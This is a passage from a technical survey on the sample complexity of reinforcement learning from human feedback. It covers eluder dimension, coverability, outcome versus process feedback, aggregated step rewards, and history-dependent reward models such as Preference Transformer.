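With noisy labels, one episode cannot rule out a candidate, so the definition needs a tolerance ε. An input x is ε-independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, x_n if the class contains two functions f and g with

√( Σ_i (f(x_i) − g(x_i))² ) ≤ ε and |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ ε.

An input x is ε′-independent of earlier inputs if two functions in the class can nearly agree on those inputs and still differ by more than ε′ at x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of the ones before it. In RLHF, an input is a trajectory or a pair of trajectories.

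In a linear class with d features and no noise, two candidates differ on an input x by ⟨u, x⟩, where u is the difference between their weights. If x is a weighted sum of earlier inputs on which the candidates agree, they also agree on x. A surprise therefore requires an input that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so there can be at most d surprises.

The tolerance adds a logarithm. If L and B again limit the lengths of the feature and weight vectors, u is no longer than 2B. Let V = λI + Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ with λ = ε²/(4B²). If x is ε-independent of the earlier inputs, some u satisfies uᵀVu ≤ 2ε² and |⟨u, x⟩| ≥ ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, xᵀV⁻¹x is then at least ½, and adding x to the data multiplies the determinant of V by at least 1.5. The determinant starts at λ^d and cannot exceed (λ + nL²/d)^d after n inputs, so

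n ≤ d · log(1 + 4nL²B²/(dε²)) / log 1.5.

The eluder dimension of a linear class is therefore of order d log(LB/ε). With d = 50 features, LB = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is at most about 1,120, regardless of the number of trajectories.

For unrestricted rewards on T trajectories, the eluder dimension is at least T, because two candidates can agree on every trajectory except one. A class with few candidates relative to the number of trajectories can also have a large eluder dimension. In the earlier example with 20 binary actions and one unknown winning sequence, the logarithm of the number of candidates is about 14, but the eluder dimension is at least 1,048,575. Choosing the comparisons does not help in that example, because the learner can only try one sequence after another.

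Russo and Van Roy, who introduced the eluder dimension in 2013, proved that the plausible functions' values at the chosen input can differ by more than w in at most (4β/w² + 1) · d_E rounds. Here d_E is the eluder dimension at tolerance w, and β is the squared radius of the confidence set. The differences sum to order √(d_E β T) over T rounds, which explains the √T in most of these regret bounds. For linear functions, d_E and β are both of order d, so the total is of order d√T.

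### From linear rewards to general preferences

Pacchiano and colleagues analysed the online problem with finitely many states and actions. Their trajectory rewards are linear in the trajectory's features but need not be sums of per-step rewards. Limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors set the reward scale. In a linear class, the disagreement about a pair with feature difference x is proportional to √(xᵀV⁻¹x), so the learner can calculate which comparisons would be informative.

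*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) replaced the linear reward with any preference function from a class of low eluder dimension. The preference probabilities need not come from a reward, additive or otherwise. The value lost is a shortfall in win probability, so its scale is always 0 to 1. Policies may depend on the history.

Their algorithm fits the preference function and the transition probabilities by least squares and builds a confidence set for each. Among the policies that could still be nearly optimal, it runs the pair for which predictions vary most across the confidence sets. Even policies run mainly for information are therefore good as far as the learner knows. Over K episodes, the regret is of order √K times a polynomial in H and the complexity of the preference and transition classes, including their eluder dimensions. For linear preference functions, Chen,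 Zhong and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound.

The theorem requires a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy, but Wang and colleagues point out that the von Neumann winner always meets this condition. They also note that the algorithm is computationally inefficient even with few states and actions.

For a linear reward with d features followed by a link function, the eluder dimension is at most of order d · q², up to logarithms, where q is the link's largest slope divided by its smallest. The sigmoid's largest slope is ¼ and its smallest is 1/κ, so q = κ/4. This makes q² about 1.6 if reward differences reach 1 and about 1,400 if they reach 5. One-sided preferences can therefore make the bound large even when the reward has few features.

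### A translator from comparisons to rewards

Many algorithms already exist for learners that observe rewards. Wang and colleagues make them usable for RLHF with a preference-to-reward interface, which supplies the rewards an algorithm requests and queries people only when necessary.

The interface first generates one trajectory τ₀ with a random policy. It also keeps a set of reward functions that fit the data. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface checks whether all functions in the set agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀) to within 2ε₀. If they do, it returns the value from any of them. Otherwise it asks people m times to compare τ with τ₀, converts the observed win rate into a reward difference through the link function, and removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

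Every trajectory that goes to people is ε₀-independent of the earlier ones, because two functions that fit all earlier answers disagree about it by at least 2ε₀. The number of such trajectories is therefore at most the eluder dimension d_E of the reward class, after adding an unknown constant to each reward. The errors of all answers together must stay below about ε₀, which requires m to be of order κ²d_E/ε₀². The total is about

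κ² d_E² / ε₀²

comparisons, up to logarithms. This number does not grow with the number of episodes that the algorithm runs.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The true reward must be in the class.
- The learner must know the link function, and its slope must stay above a positive limit over all possible reward differences.
- The underlying algorithm must be robust, meaning that it still finds an ε-optimal policy when every reward is wrong by up to 2ε₀.

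Algorithms for small numbers of states and actions usually tolerate errors of order ε/H. For linear rewards, the eluder dimension remains of order d despite the unknown constant. For other classes, Wang and colleagues' best general bound on the eluder dimension of the enlarged class is of order H · d_E^1.5/ε₀, where d_E now denotes the eluder dimension of the original class.

People must compare the same kind of object that the algorithm needs rewards for. Most standard algorithms need a reward for each step, so people would have to compare single state-action pairs by their immediate reward. The total reward is then the sum of the step rewards, each between 0 and 1. With S states and A actions, on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons are enough.

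If people compare complete trajectories, the algorithm must learn from one number per episode. The reward can then be any function of the trajectory with values from 0 to H, as long as the reward class has low eluder dimension. Wang and colleagues also build a dedicated algorithm for this case that plans optimistically over reward and transition models together. The number of comparisons it needs grows linearly with the eluder dimension of the reward class, while the number for the interface grows cubically. But it uses a human comparison in every round, even while it is still learning the transitions.

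Learning the reward and learning the transition probabilities can differ greatly in difficulty. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026), several sources label the same trajectories in each round. Additional sources do not make the transition probabilities easier to learn, because they provide more labels but no more trajectories.

### Coverability

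A low eluder dimension is a strong requirement, which neural networks and even some simple nonlinear functions do not meet. Chen, Jia and colleagues avoid it for additive rewards by measuring how varied the environment is, instead of how often the reward class can surprise the learner. They use the coverability coefficient,

C_cov = min over μ₁, …, μ_H of max over h, π, s and a of d_h^π(s, a)/μ_h(s, a),

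where d_h^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π reaches state s and takes action a at step h. This is the per-step concentrability of the best possible dataset, one that covers all candidate policies at once. The learner does not need to know or possess that dataset.

The best μ_h gives each state-action pair a weight proportional to the highest probability with which any policy reaches it. C_cov is therefore the sum of those highest probabilities at the step where the sum is largest. It is at most the number of state-action pairs and can be far smaller. Suppose a robot with four possible actions sees a random camera image at each step, and its actions do not influence the images. Even with billions of possible images, C_cov is 4, because the image probabilities sum to 1 and each image is counted once for each of the four actions.

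The algorithm searches over a value function f and a per-step reward function R at the same time. In each round it chooses the pair that maximises

λ f₁(s₁) − L_B(f, R) − L_R(R).

The first term, the predicted value of the starting state, makes the choice optimistic. L_B measures how much f violates the Bellman recursion for the rewards R, and L_R is the squared error in predicting the observed outcomes from the sum of those rewards. The constant λ balances optimism against fit.

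The learner then takes the policy π that is greedy for f and runs H episodes. In episode h, it follows π for the first h steps and a fixed Markov reference policy for the rest. These switches help it to attribute the outcome to individual steps. Let D_h(s, a) be the error of R at step h, and let D̄_h(s) be the expected total error from state s onwards under the reference policy. After h steps of π, the expected error in the outcome is

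D₁(s₁, a₁) + … + D_h(s_h, a_h) + D̄_{h+1}(s_{h+1}).

If the outcomes are nearly right for both h − 1 and h, subtracting one expression from the other shows that D_h(s_h, a_h) + D̄_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − D̄_h(s_h) is nearly zero. The remaining error has the form of potential-based shaping, so it cancels over the trajectory. The proof can then treat each step separately, which is why the bound contains state-action coverability instead of a coefficient for complete trajectories.

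When total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the function classes have about d parameters, the algorithm needs

C_cov · d · H³/ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The reward at each step can be any function in the chosen class, linear or not. The classes must contain the true reward and value functions, and a further class must satisfy completeness, as in the offline actor-critic method of Ren and Xie.

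This result requires the reward to be additive. In the example with one winning sequence, there is one state per step and C_cov is 2, but the learner still has to search through the sequences. Putting the history into the state would make the reward additive, but C_cov would then be 2^20 for 20 binary actions, because for each sequence there is a policy that always produces it. C_cov is also very large in text generation unless the candidate policies are restricted. If no candidate policy makes any response more than M times as likely as a reference model does, C_cov is at most M.

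A version for comparisons has the same dependence on C_cov, d, H and ε. It compares each trajectory with one from the reference policy, and subtracts the estimated value of the reference policy from f₁(s₁). Without this subtraction, the learner could raise its predicted value by adding a constant to all rewards. The bound does not show a factor that depends on how consistently people choose. If β is the log-odds of preferring a trajectory with total reward 1 to one with total reward 0, the factor in the proof is 4e^(2β)/β², which is about 30 for β = 1 and about 19 million for β = 10.

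### Why fitting the reward first can fail

A simpler design would fit the step rewards to the outcomes, then pass them to a standard exploration algorithm as if they were observations. Chen, Jia and colleagues give a two-step example in which this design never finds the best policy. The first action makes no difference, and there are two candidate reward functions.

| | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 | Total with action 1 | Total with action 2 |
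|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False reward | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The standard algorithm here is GOLF, which keeps all value functions with small Bellman errors and follows the one with the highest starting value. At first it follows one whose starting value is 0.59, which leads it to choose action 2 at the second step. The outcome, 0.39, fits both reward functions equally well. Suppose the fit returns the false one.

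GOLF then receives step rewards of 0 and 0.39. At the first step, the correct value function predicts 0.40, but these rewards imply 0.20. At the second, it predicts 0.19, but the reward is 0.39. Its squared errors total 0.08 per episode, compared with 0.04 for the overoptimistic candidate, so GOLF discards the correct value function first.

One of the other two candidates would choose action 1, but GOLF never follows it because it has the same error as the overoptimistic candidate and a lower starting value. The last candidate fits the false rewards exactly and chooses action 2. The learner therefore never tries action 1 and loses 0.01 in every episode.

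Joint optimism avoids the trap. As long as the data contain only action 2 at the second step, the true reward and the correct value function together fit the data perfectly and predict a value of 0.40. The false reward and its value function also fit perfectly but predict only 0.39. The overoptimistic candidate has an error of 0.04 per episode with either reward, so after about 4.75λ episodes its accumulated error outweighs its higher predicted value. The learner then follows the correct value function, tries action 1 and sees outcomes that contradict the false reward.

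The failure depends on an unlucky choice between two equally good fits, and on collecting data only with the greedy policy. Some episodes with action 1 at the second step would expose the false reward. The example therefore rules out a general guarantee for this procedure, but a method that fits the reward first and explores more widely could still succeed. Wang and colleagues raise a related objection to learning the complete reward before starting reinforcement learning. They argue that, without a good existing dataset, collecting the necessary trajectories is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

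### Deterministic transitions

The joint search is expensive because L_B contains a minimisation of its own. If transitions are deterministic, the learner can drop both the Bellman loss and the separate reward class. The Bellman equation then holds exactly along every trajectory, so each step's reward is Q_h(s_h, a_h) − V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}), and a value function f determines a prediction for the outcome:

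R^f(τ) = Σ_h [ f_h(s_h, a_h) − max_a f_{h+1}(s_{h+1}, a) ].

The learner maximises λf₁(s₁) minus the squared error of this prediction, and needs only one episode per round. The value class must contain the true optimal value function but need not satisfy completeness. In the two-step example, the overoptimistic candidate predicts an outcome of 0.59 where the learner observes 0.39, so it soon accumulates squared error. The correct value function predicts 0.39 and has the highest starting value among the candidates that fit the data.

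With random transitions, the same prediction would be wrong even for the correct value function, because V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) varies with the next state while the expected reward does not. The squared error would then partly measure this variation.

The rewards are again additive with totals between 0 and 1, and the number of episodes is of order C′_cov · d · H⁴/ε², where C′_cov is the average coverability over starting states. Powers of H can be compared only between bounds that use the same reward scale. If each step's reward can reach 1, totals can reach H, and an error of ε on that scale corresponds to an error of ε/H when totals are at most 1. The table shows how the number of episodes depends on H for additive rewards, omitting other factors.

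| Method | Feedback | Totals up to 1 | Totals up to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOLF | Process | H² | H⁴ |
| Joint optimism | Outcome | H³ | H⁵ |
| Deterministic version | Outcome | H⁴ | H⁶ |

Wang and colleagues state the GOLF bound with H⁴ because they use the larger reward scale, while *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021), which introduced GOLF, limits total reward to 1. On either scale, the bound for joint optimism with outcome feedback is larger by a factor of H than the bound for GOLF with process feedback.

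### A sum that hides what the steps reveal

Chen, Jia and colleagues prove that, even for additive rewards, outcome feedback can be exponentially worse than process feedback when a guarantee relies on the structure of the reward class. Their example has only two steps, known deterministic transitions and total rewards between 0 and 1.

Take N unit vectors in d dimensions, no two of which have an inner product above b = ⅔. With a high enough dimension there is room for very many such vectors, and the proof uses N of order 1.5^(d/2). One of them, v, is hidden. The learner chooses a vector a as its first action, and the second state is then a itself. The second action has no effect. The average rewards are

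R₁ = ⅓ [ max(⟨a, v⟩ − b, 0) + ⟨a, v⟩ + 1 ] and R₂ = ⅓ [ 1 − ⟨a, v⟩ ].

Each step's reward is a generalized linear function, that is, a function of one inner product with the hidden vector. The slope of R₁ in that inner product is always between ⅓ and ⅔, and R₂ is linear. Neither has a flat part, so each step's reward shows how close a is to v.

| ⟨a, v⟩ | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
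| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.3 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.667 |
| 1 (a = v) | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

With process feedback, the second reward alone is a noisy linear measurement of v. The learner can estimate v from about d directions and needs order d²/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy. With outcome feedback, the two linear terms cancel, and the total is

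⅔ + ⅓ max(⟨a, v⟩ − b, 0).

This is ⅔ for every action except v. The learner learns almost nothing about v from a wrong guess, so it has to test the vectors one by one, which takes at least on the order of N episodes. For d = 100, N is about 640 million, while d² is 10,000. Comparisons would not help either, because any two wrong actions have equal rewards and a person would prefer each half the time.

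This cannot happen with linear step rewards. If the features at different steps cancel along some direction of the weights, the outcome does not depend on that direction, and neither does the policy's value, which is the average of the same sum. Without the max(·) term in R₁, every total would be ⅔ and there would be nothing to learn. With that nonlinear term, the part of the reward that determines the best action remains in the total after the part that guides the search cancels.

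The argument for linear rewards relies on their sum also being linear. In this example, each step's reward has an eluder dimension of order d, up to logarithms, but the class of totals has an eluder dimension of at least N − 1. A guarantee based on the eluder dimension of the step rewards therefore does not carry over to outcome feedback. The upper bound based on coverability is consistent with this example, because for each of the N actions there is a policy that chooses it with certainty, so C_cov is N.

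### Thompson sampling and a newer dimension

Optimistic algorithms search a confidence set for the best case, which is hard for large classes. Thompson sampling instead draws one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its plausibility given the data, and acts as if it were true. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) measures the difficulty of its nonlinear setting by the eluder dimension and the bracketing number of the reward and transition models.

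Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, sample value functions instead. A candidate f implies a reward at each step h, equal to f_h minus the expected value of f_{h+1} at the next state. The sum of these rewards determines the probability of each label. This calculation requires the transition probabilities, which the main analysis assumes are known. The rewards are additive, with each step's reward between 0 and 1 and the total at most H.

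The regret bound grows as √T and also depends on the bracketing number, the Bellman eluder dimension and H. The Bellman eluder dimension applies the eluder count to the errors of value functions in the Bellman recursion. The bound is on Bayesian regret, which is averaged over a prior distribution of problems, so it need not hold for each problem.

The bound also depends polynomially on κ. Feng and Fu give κ = 2 for the sigmoid, but their definition requires the slope to be at least 1/κ for all differences between −H and H. This makes κ about 22,000 for ten steps, so the √T bound can still depend exponentially on H.

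Feng and Fu's result is compatible with the two-step separation, even though Chen, Jia and colleagues describe that example as having a low Bellman eluder dimension. Their description is true if the value functions for both steps must refer to the same hidden vector, but Feng and Fu allow any first-step candidate to combine with any second-step candidate. If the second-step candidate is correct and the first-step candidate refers to a wrong vector w, the Bellman error is zero for every action except v and w. There are N − 1 such vectors, so the Bellman eluder dimension is at least about N.

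Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (ICML 2026), propose a measure that accounts for both outcome feedback and comparisons, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension. Their algorithm is a form of Q-learning, and its regret grows as √T under general function approximation. In linear MDPs, where the reward is additive and linear, the new dimension is of order dH. If the constant in their bound is the smallest slope of the link, the regret is of order

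dH√T · max(H^(3/2), κ),

up to logarithms. They call this near-optimal up to factors that depend on H and the problem. The κ factor can be the larger one. For H = 10, H^(3/2) is about 32, and κ exceeds that as soon as reward differences reach about 3.4, where the better trajectory wins 97% of comparisons. The power of H also depends on the reward scale, which the abstract does not specify. The same regret is H times smaller when totals reach 1 instead of H.

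Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. Their bound supports this for linear MDPs with moderate preferences, but for general classes the conclusion depends on the size of the new dimension. In the two-step example, any learner that sees only outcomes needs a number of episodes exponential in d, so a regret bound polynomial in the new dimension can hold there only if that dimension is exponential in d.

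## Rewards between a sum and an arbitrary function

A sum of step rewards is comparatively easy to learn, but it cannot express many judgements about how steps fit together. An arbitrary function of the trajectory can express all of them, but learning it may mean trying almost every trajectory. Ren and Xie study rewards between these extremes. Each step has an unknown reward, and an aggregation rule that the learner knows combines the step rewards into a reward for the trajectory:

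R(τ; r) = agg( r₁(s₁, a₁), …, r_H(s_H, a_H) ).

The learner has a fixed dataset with one score per trajectory. Each score has average R(τ; r⋆), which the learner tries to maximise. Other rules for combining step rewards have the same number of unknown step rewards as a sum, so one might expect them to need a similar amount of data.

### When every step must succeed

The all-success rule, which multiplies step rewards of 0 or 1, is a counterexample to this. If one of two actions is right at each step, the rule gives the earlier problem with a single winning sequence, except that the reward is now computed from separate step rewards. When coin flips choose the actions in the data, C_st is again 2, but only one trajectory in 2^H succeeds.

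To prove that learning is hard, Ren and Xie compare two candidate sequences. The labels differ between the candidates only on those two sequences, and n trajectories include either of them with probability at most n · 2^(1−H). Otherwise the data are identical, and the learner cannot tell which candidate is correct. A policy whose most likely action is wrong at even one step succeeds at most half the time. For at least one candidate, the expected loss is therefore at least

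¼ (1 − n · 2^(1−H)).

This is at least 1/8 whenever n is at most 2^(H−2), which is 262,144 for H = 20.

The proof uses only two of the 2^H candidates, so the number of trajectories actually needed is higher. If every sequence is equally likely to be the right one, a learner that has seen no success can do little better than guess. The learner's expected loss is therefore about the probability that it has seen no success, which is 78% after 262,144 trajectories. Reducing the loss to 1/8 takes about 2.2 million trajectories.

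With process feedback, a single trajectory would be enough to learn the right action at each step, because a label of 1 means that the action taken was right and a label of 0 means that the other action was. The step rewards are therefore easy to learn from step labels, but hard to infer from their product.

The result also depends on the policy that collected the data. If that policy takes the right action 90% of the time at each step, about 12% of 20-step trajectories succeed. One success reveals the whole correct sequence, so the learner needs about eight trajectories on average. All-success rewards are a serious problem when the policy almost never succeeds.

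### Rules that work backwards

To keep the Bellman recursion, Ren and Xie consider rules that one can compute backwards from the last step. Let R_h be the combined reward from step h onwards. It satisfies

R_h = g_h(r_h(s_h, a_h), R_{h+1}),

starting from a fixed number after the last step. For a sum, g_h(u, v) = u + v and the starting number is 0. For all-success, g_h(u, v) = uv and it is 1. They require four properties:

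- The function has the form g_h(u, v) = m_h(u) · v + b_h(u), a straight line in the future reward v.
- The multiplier m_h(u) lies between 0 and 1.
- Neither m_h nor b_h changes more than L times as fast as the step reward u.
- For every candidate value function and policy, some step reward would make that value function satisfy the recursion exactly.

The first property lets the learner replace an uncertain future reward with its average. This does not work for a maximum. Suppose the current reward is 0.5 and the future reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The larger of the two is 0.75 on average, but replacing the future reward with its average of 0.5 gives a maximum of 0.5.

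The second property means that earlier steps can shrink the future reward or add to it, but never make a worse future preferable to a better one. The best policy can therefore be Markov again. The reward for matching actions violates this property. If the step rewards are the actions themselves, its first-step function is (2u − 1)v + 1 − u. When the first action is 0, the multiplier on v is −1, which reverses which second action is better, so an agent facing an arbitrary first action has to remember it. The fourth property is a technical condition for the proof, and extending the rule to step rewards outside their usual range often satisfies it.

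Whether a rule qualifies can depend on the values that step rewards may take. The maximum does not qualify in general, but it does when every step reward is 0 or 1. It is then 1 if at least one step succeeded and 0 otherwise, and the maximum of two values u and v equals u + (1 − u)v, which has the required form.

### Two ways to lose information

Even a rule with the right form can hide the step rewards. Ren and Xie measure this loss with two coefficients. They write the first as κ, but ρ avoids confusion with the link constant:

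ρ = max over r ≠ r′ of Σ_h E[(r_h − r′_h)²] / E[(R(τ; r) − R(τ; r′))²].

The averages are over the data, and r and r′ are candidate step rewards. The coefficient is large if two candidates differ greatly at individual steps but give almost the same outcomes. For a finite set of candidates, least squares on the outcomes estimates the step rewards with a total squared error of order ρV²/n, up to a logarithmic factor, where V is the largest possible outcome. Ren and Xie also prove that the number of trajectories needed to distinguish two candidates can be proportional to the ratio for that pair.

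The second coefficient, χ, measures what the backward calculation loses. Let T_r f be the value function after one backward step, so that (T_r f)_h(s, a) = g_h(r_h(s, a), average of f_{h+1} at the next state). Then

χ = max of Σ_h E[(r_h − r′_h)²] / Σ_h E[((T_r f)_h − (T_r′ f)_h)²],

where the maximum is over policies, value functions f and pairs of candidate rewards. If χ is large, two different step rewards can produce nearly the same targets for the value function.

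In the all-success problem with coin-flip data, two candidate sequences can have opposite actions at every step. Their step rewards then always differ, but their outcomes differ on only two of the 2^H sequences. Therefore, ρ is at least H · 2^(H−1), or about 10.5 million for 20 steps.

The second coefficient, χ, can also be large. Under a product, the backward step multiplies any difference in the current reward by the probability that all later steps succeed. If this probability is at least p, then χ is at most 1/p². A policy with a 90% chance of success at each of 19 remaining steps has p = 0.135 and 1/p² = 55. With a 50% chance at each step, 1/p² is about 2.7 × 10¹¹. If later success is impossible, χ is infinite, and because χ covers every policy and value function under consideration, one such case can be enough.

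### A guarantee for structured rules

Generalized OPAC adapts the actor-critic method that Ren and Xie developed for sums. It predicts each outcome with the known rule and uses g_h in the Bellman recursion. It also multiplies the policy term for step h by the product of the multipliers from all earlier steps. Under the all-success rule, this product is 1 until a step fails and 0 afterward, because later actions can no longer affect the outcome.

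If the true rewards are among the candidates and the value functions satisfy the same kind of completeness condition as before, the loss is of order

V²L√(ρH²C_st/n) + V²L√(χH⁴/n),

up to logarithms and an optimisation error that more rounds of training reduce. The number of trajectories needed is therefore polynomial in H only if ρ and χ are too.

The guarantee is loose for ordinary sums. Although χ is 1, ρ is infinite if the candidates include two rewards with the same totals, such as a reward and a copy of it with 0.1 moved from the first step to the second. Ren and Xie note that the earlier comparison of trajectory distributions can then replace ρ, giving a bound as if ρ were 1. With step rewards of up to 1, V = H and the general bound is still of order H⁴/√n, whereas their dedicated result for sums is H²/√n when coverage is good. For ten steps, the general bound requires about 10,000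 times as many trajectories.

A large ρ does not always make it hard to find a good policy either. Suppose the outcome is 1 if at least one step succeeds, and the data again come from coin flips. Then ρ is as large as for all-success, because outcomes almost never reveal which actions are right. But flipping coins succeeds in all but one of 2^H trajectories, so for H = 20, a learner that copies the data fails with probability less than one in a million.

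Ren and Xie apply their conditions to several rules:

| Rule | g_h(u, v) | Does it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | u + v | Yes |
| All steps succeed | uv | It has the right form, but ρ and χ can be exponential in H |
| Exponential utility, e^(λ × total) | e^(λu) · v | Only if λu is never positive; the coefficients can still be exponential |
| Game over after a reward of 0 or less | u + v if u > 0, otherwise u | No, because the multiplier jumps from 0 to 1 |
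| Largest step reward | max(u, v) | No, because it is not a straight line in v |

The game-over rule can also give the same score to an episode that fails and one that doesn't. Rewards of 1, 1 and −1 end the episode in failure at the third step with a total of 1, and ten rewards of 0.1 also total 1 without any failure. A smoother version of the rule can meet the conditions, but it may still be impossible to tell from the score when the episode stopped.

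Some nonlinear rules keep both coefficients moderate. One example is an outcome of 1 − e^(−c × total), where each additional unit of reward raises the outcome by less than the one before. Its step function is e^(−cu) · v + 1 − e^(−cu), which has the required form. Suppose there is one state per step, coin flips chose between two actions, and the learner knows that action 0 always earns ½. With c = 1/H, ρ is at most about 15H² and χ at most about 7.4H², provided the value functions stay within the attainable range. For 20 steps, these limits are about 5,900 and 3,000. If c stays fixed, the limits grow exponentially in H, because outcomes level off near 1 and the differences between good trajectories almost disappear.

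All these results assume that the learner knows the rule. If it uses the wrong one, it can choose a bad policy even with perfect knowledge of the step rewards. Suppose a task requires success at all three steps. One policy succeeds at all three half the time and fails at all three otherwise, while another always succeeds at two. A learner that sums the step rewards would choose the second policy, which averages 2 against 1.5 but never completes the task. Ren and Xie list the need to know the rule as a limitation and leave open which broader structures would make learning feasible.

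### Reward models with a memory

An annotator who has watched a video has not agreed to any particular rule. Some researchers therefore train neural networks to learn how earlier events affect later judgements. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, still score a trajectory by a sum, but let each step's reward depend on a memory of what has happened so far:

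R(τ) = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t, m_t).

A recurrent network called an LSTM updates the memory m_t after every step. It learns from the trajectory's total score alone, as in multiple-instance learning, where each label applies to a whole collection of items and the model must infer what each item contributed.

They tested the idea on five simulated tasks. In one, an agent must collect a key before a treasure zone gives any reward, but the state records only the agent's position. A network that scores each state and action separately predicted total scores with a mean squared error of 7.76. The best model overall, an LSTM that also receives the current state and action directly when scoring a step, had an error of 0.39. Both figures are averages over ten repeats.

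The agents also needed the memory, performing poorly when Early and colleagues gave them the true reward but not the hidden information, such as whether they held the key. Agents given the learned reward and the learned memory came close to those given the true reward and the true hidden information. On two tasks, the agents with the learned reward and memory did better, perhaps because the learned memory was easier to use.

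These tasks show that a network can recover a reward that depends on history. They are not evidence that human judgements have this form, because a program produced all the labels from rules that Early and colleagues designed to require memory.

### Weighting the steps

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, trained a reward model on human comparisons between pairs of clips. The model gives each step a reward r̂_t that depends on everything up to that point, and a weight w_t that depends on the whole clip. The weights sum to 1, and the Bradley–Terry model compares the weighted sums Σ_t w_t r̂_t of the two clips. This lets a few critical moments, such as a simulated robot turning over, count for more than the rest.

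The comparison included an additive model and an LSTM that gives every step equal weight. All three reward models learned from the same 100 to 1,000 pairs per task, which the researchers labeled themselves. The same offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a policy on each learned reward. The table gives average scores over four tasks of each type, with eight runs per task. The first column of scores is for policies trained on the benchmark's own reward.

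| Tasks | Benchmark reward | Additive | LSTM, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Locomotion | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robot manipulation | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

Preference Transformer had the highest average of the three learned rewards on nine of the twelve tasks. Its advantage was large in the mazes and small in the manipulation tasks, where the differences were mostly within the variation between runs.

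The LSTM also depends on history, but it did only slightly better than the additive model in the mazes and did worse in manipulation, so memory alone does not explain the results. Preference Transformer adds weights and also uses a different network, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the human labels with a program that always prefers the clip with the higher total benchmark reward. An additive model can represent these labels exactly, but Preference Transformer still performed well. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's use of history produces step rewards that are easier for a policy to learn from. Part of its advantage with human labels may have the same cause, in which case that part is weak evidence about how people judge.

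### When the fit to an additive model is misleading

Kim and colleagues also found that people's judgements often differed from the program's. In a maze, for example, a person noticed which way the simulated robot was heading, which the program did not take into account. The benchmark's total reward is therefore a poor model of the human judgements, but another additive reward might fit them. A reward for each bit of progress towards the goal would favour the clip in which the robot heads the right way.

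*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* considers this question directly. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) distinguishes three models of how people compare clips: by the reward collected during the clip, by how far the behaviour falls short of optimal, or by the change in expected return. The change in expected return is the reward collected in the clip plus the change in the value of the state, V(s_end) − V(s_start). One can write it as

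Σ_t [ r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) ],

which is again a sum over steps, with the form of potential-based shaping. A person who judges clips this way may seem to contradict an additive reward when the researcher counts only the reward collected so far. An additive model whose step rewards may depend on the next state could fit such judgements exactly.

Other judgements are harder to write as a sum. Early et al. and Kim et al. both cite psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how people remember experiences. Under the peak-end rule, an idea from that literature, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. If the judgement is the average of the rewards at those two points, step rewards of 3, 3, 3 and 0 give 1.5, while 0, 0, 2 and 2 give 2. A person who judges this way would prefer the second trajectory, although its total is 4 instead of 9. A model that learned this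 rule would predict the person's choices better, but a policy trained on it would give up reward at earlier steps for a good ending. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the rule reflects what the person wants or only how they remember the experience.

### Better predictions and better policies

A reward model can also predict outcomes well and still train a poor policy for purely technical reasons. One model that Early and colleagues tested processes the whole trajectory and predicts the score from its final memory state, without first assigning rewards to steps. It predicted total scores best in the key task and in a modified Lunar Lander, where a craft has to land, wait, take off again and hover.

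Training an agent requires a reward for every step, so they used the change in the predicted score from one step to the next. These changes add up to the final prediction. If the agent maximises the undiscounted total and its state includes the memory, the way the total is divided among steps does not affect the best policy, but in practice it greatly affected learning. Agents trained on this model almost never earned the reward for hovering in Lunar Lander. The LSTM that learned step rewards directly also received the current state and action, and agents trained on it reached about 200 points for hovering.

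Preference Transformer has a related mismatch. It fits human choices with the weighted sum but trains the policy on the unweighted step rewards r̂_t. Suppose one clip has step rewards of 1 and 0 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has two step rewards of 0.6 with equal weights. The preference model scores the first clip higher, at 0.9 against 0.6. Their unweighted totals are 1 and 1.2, so a policy that maximises the total would favour the second. The scores in the table are therefore direct evidence about the learned step rewards but only indirect evidence about the preference model.

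An additive model can have the same problem. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six states and comparisons among four trajectories. The learned reward for one step is 3, but the true value is 2. The only compared trajectory that contains this step won both of its comparisons, so the error slightly raises the likelihood of the recorded labels. But the policy can also reach the step by a route that nobody compared, and the inflated reward makes that route look better than the true best one. Held-out comparisons of the same trajectories would not reveal the mistake, as with the additive model of matching actions.

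### Adding to the state instead

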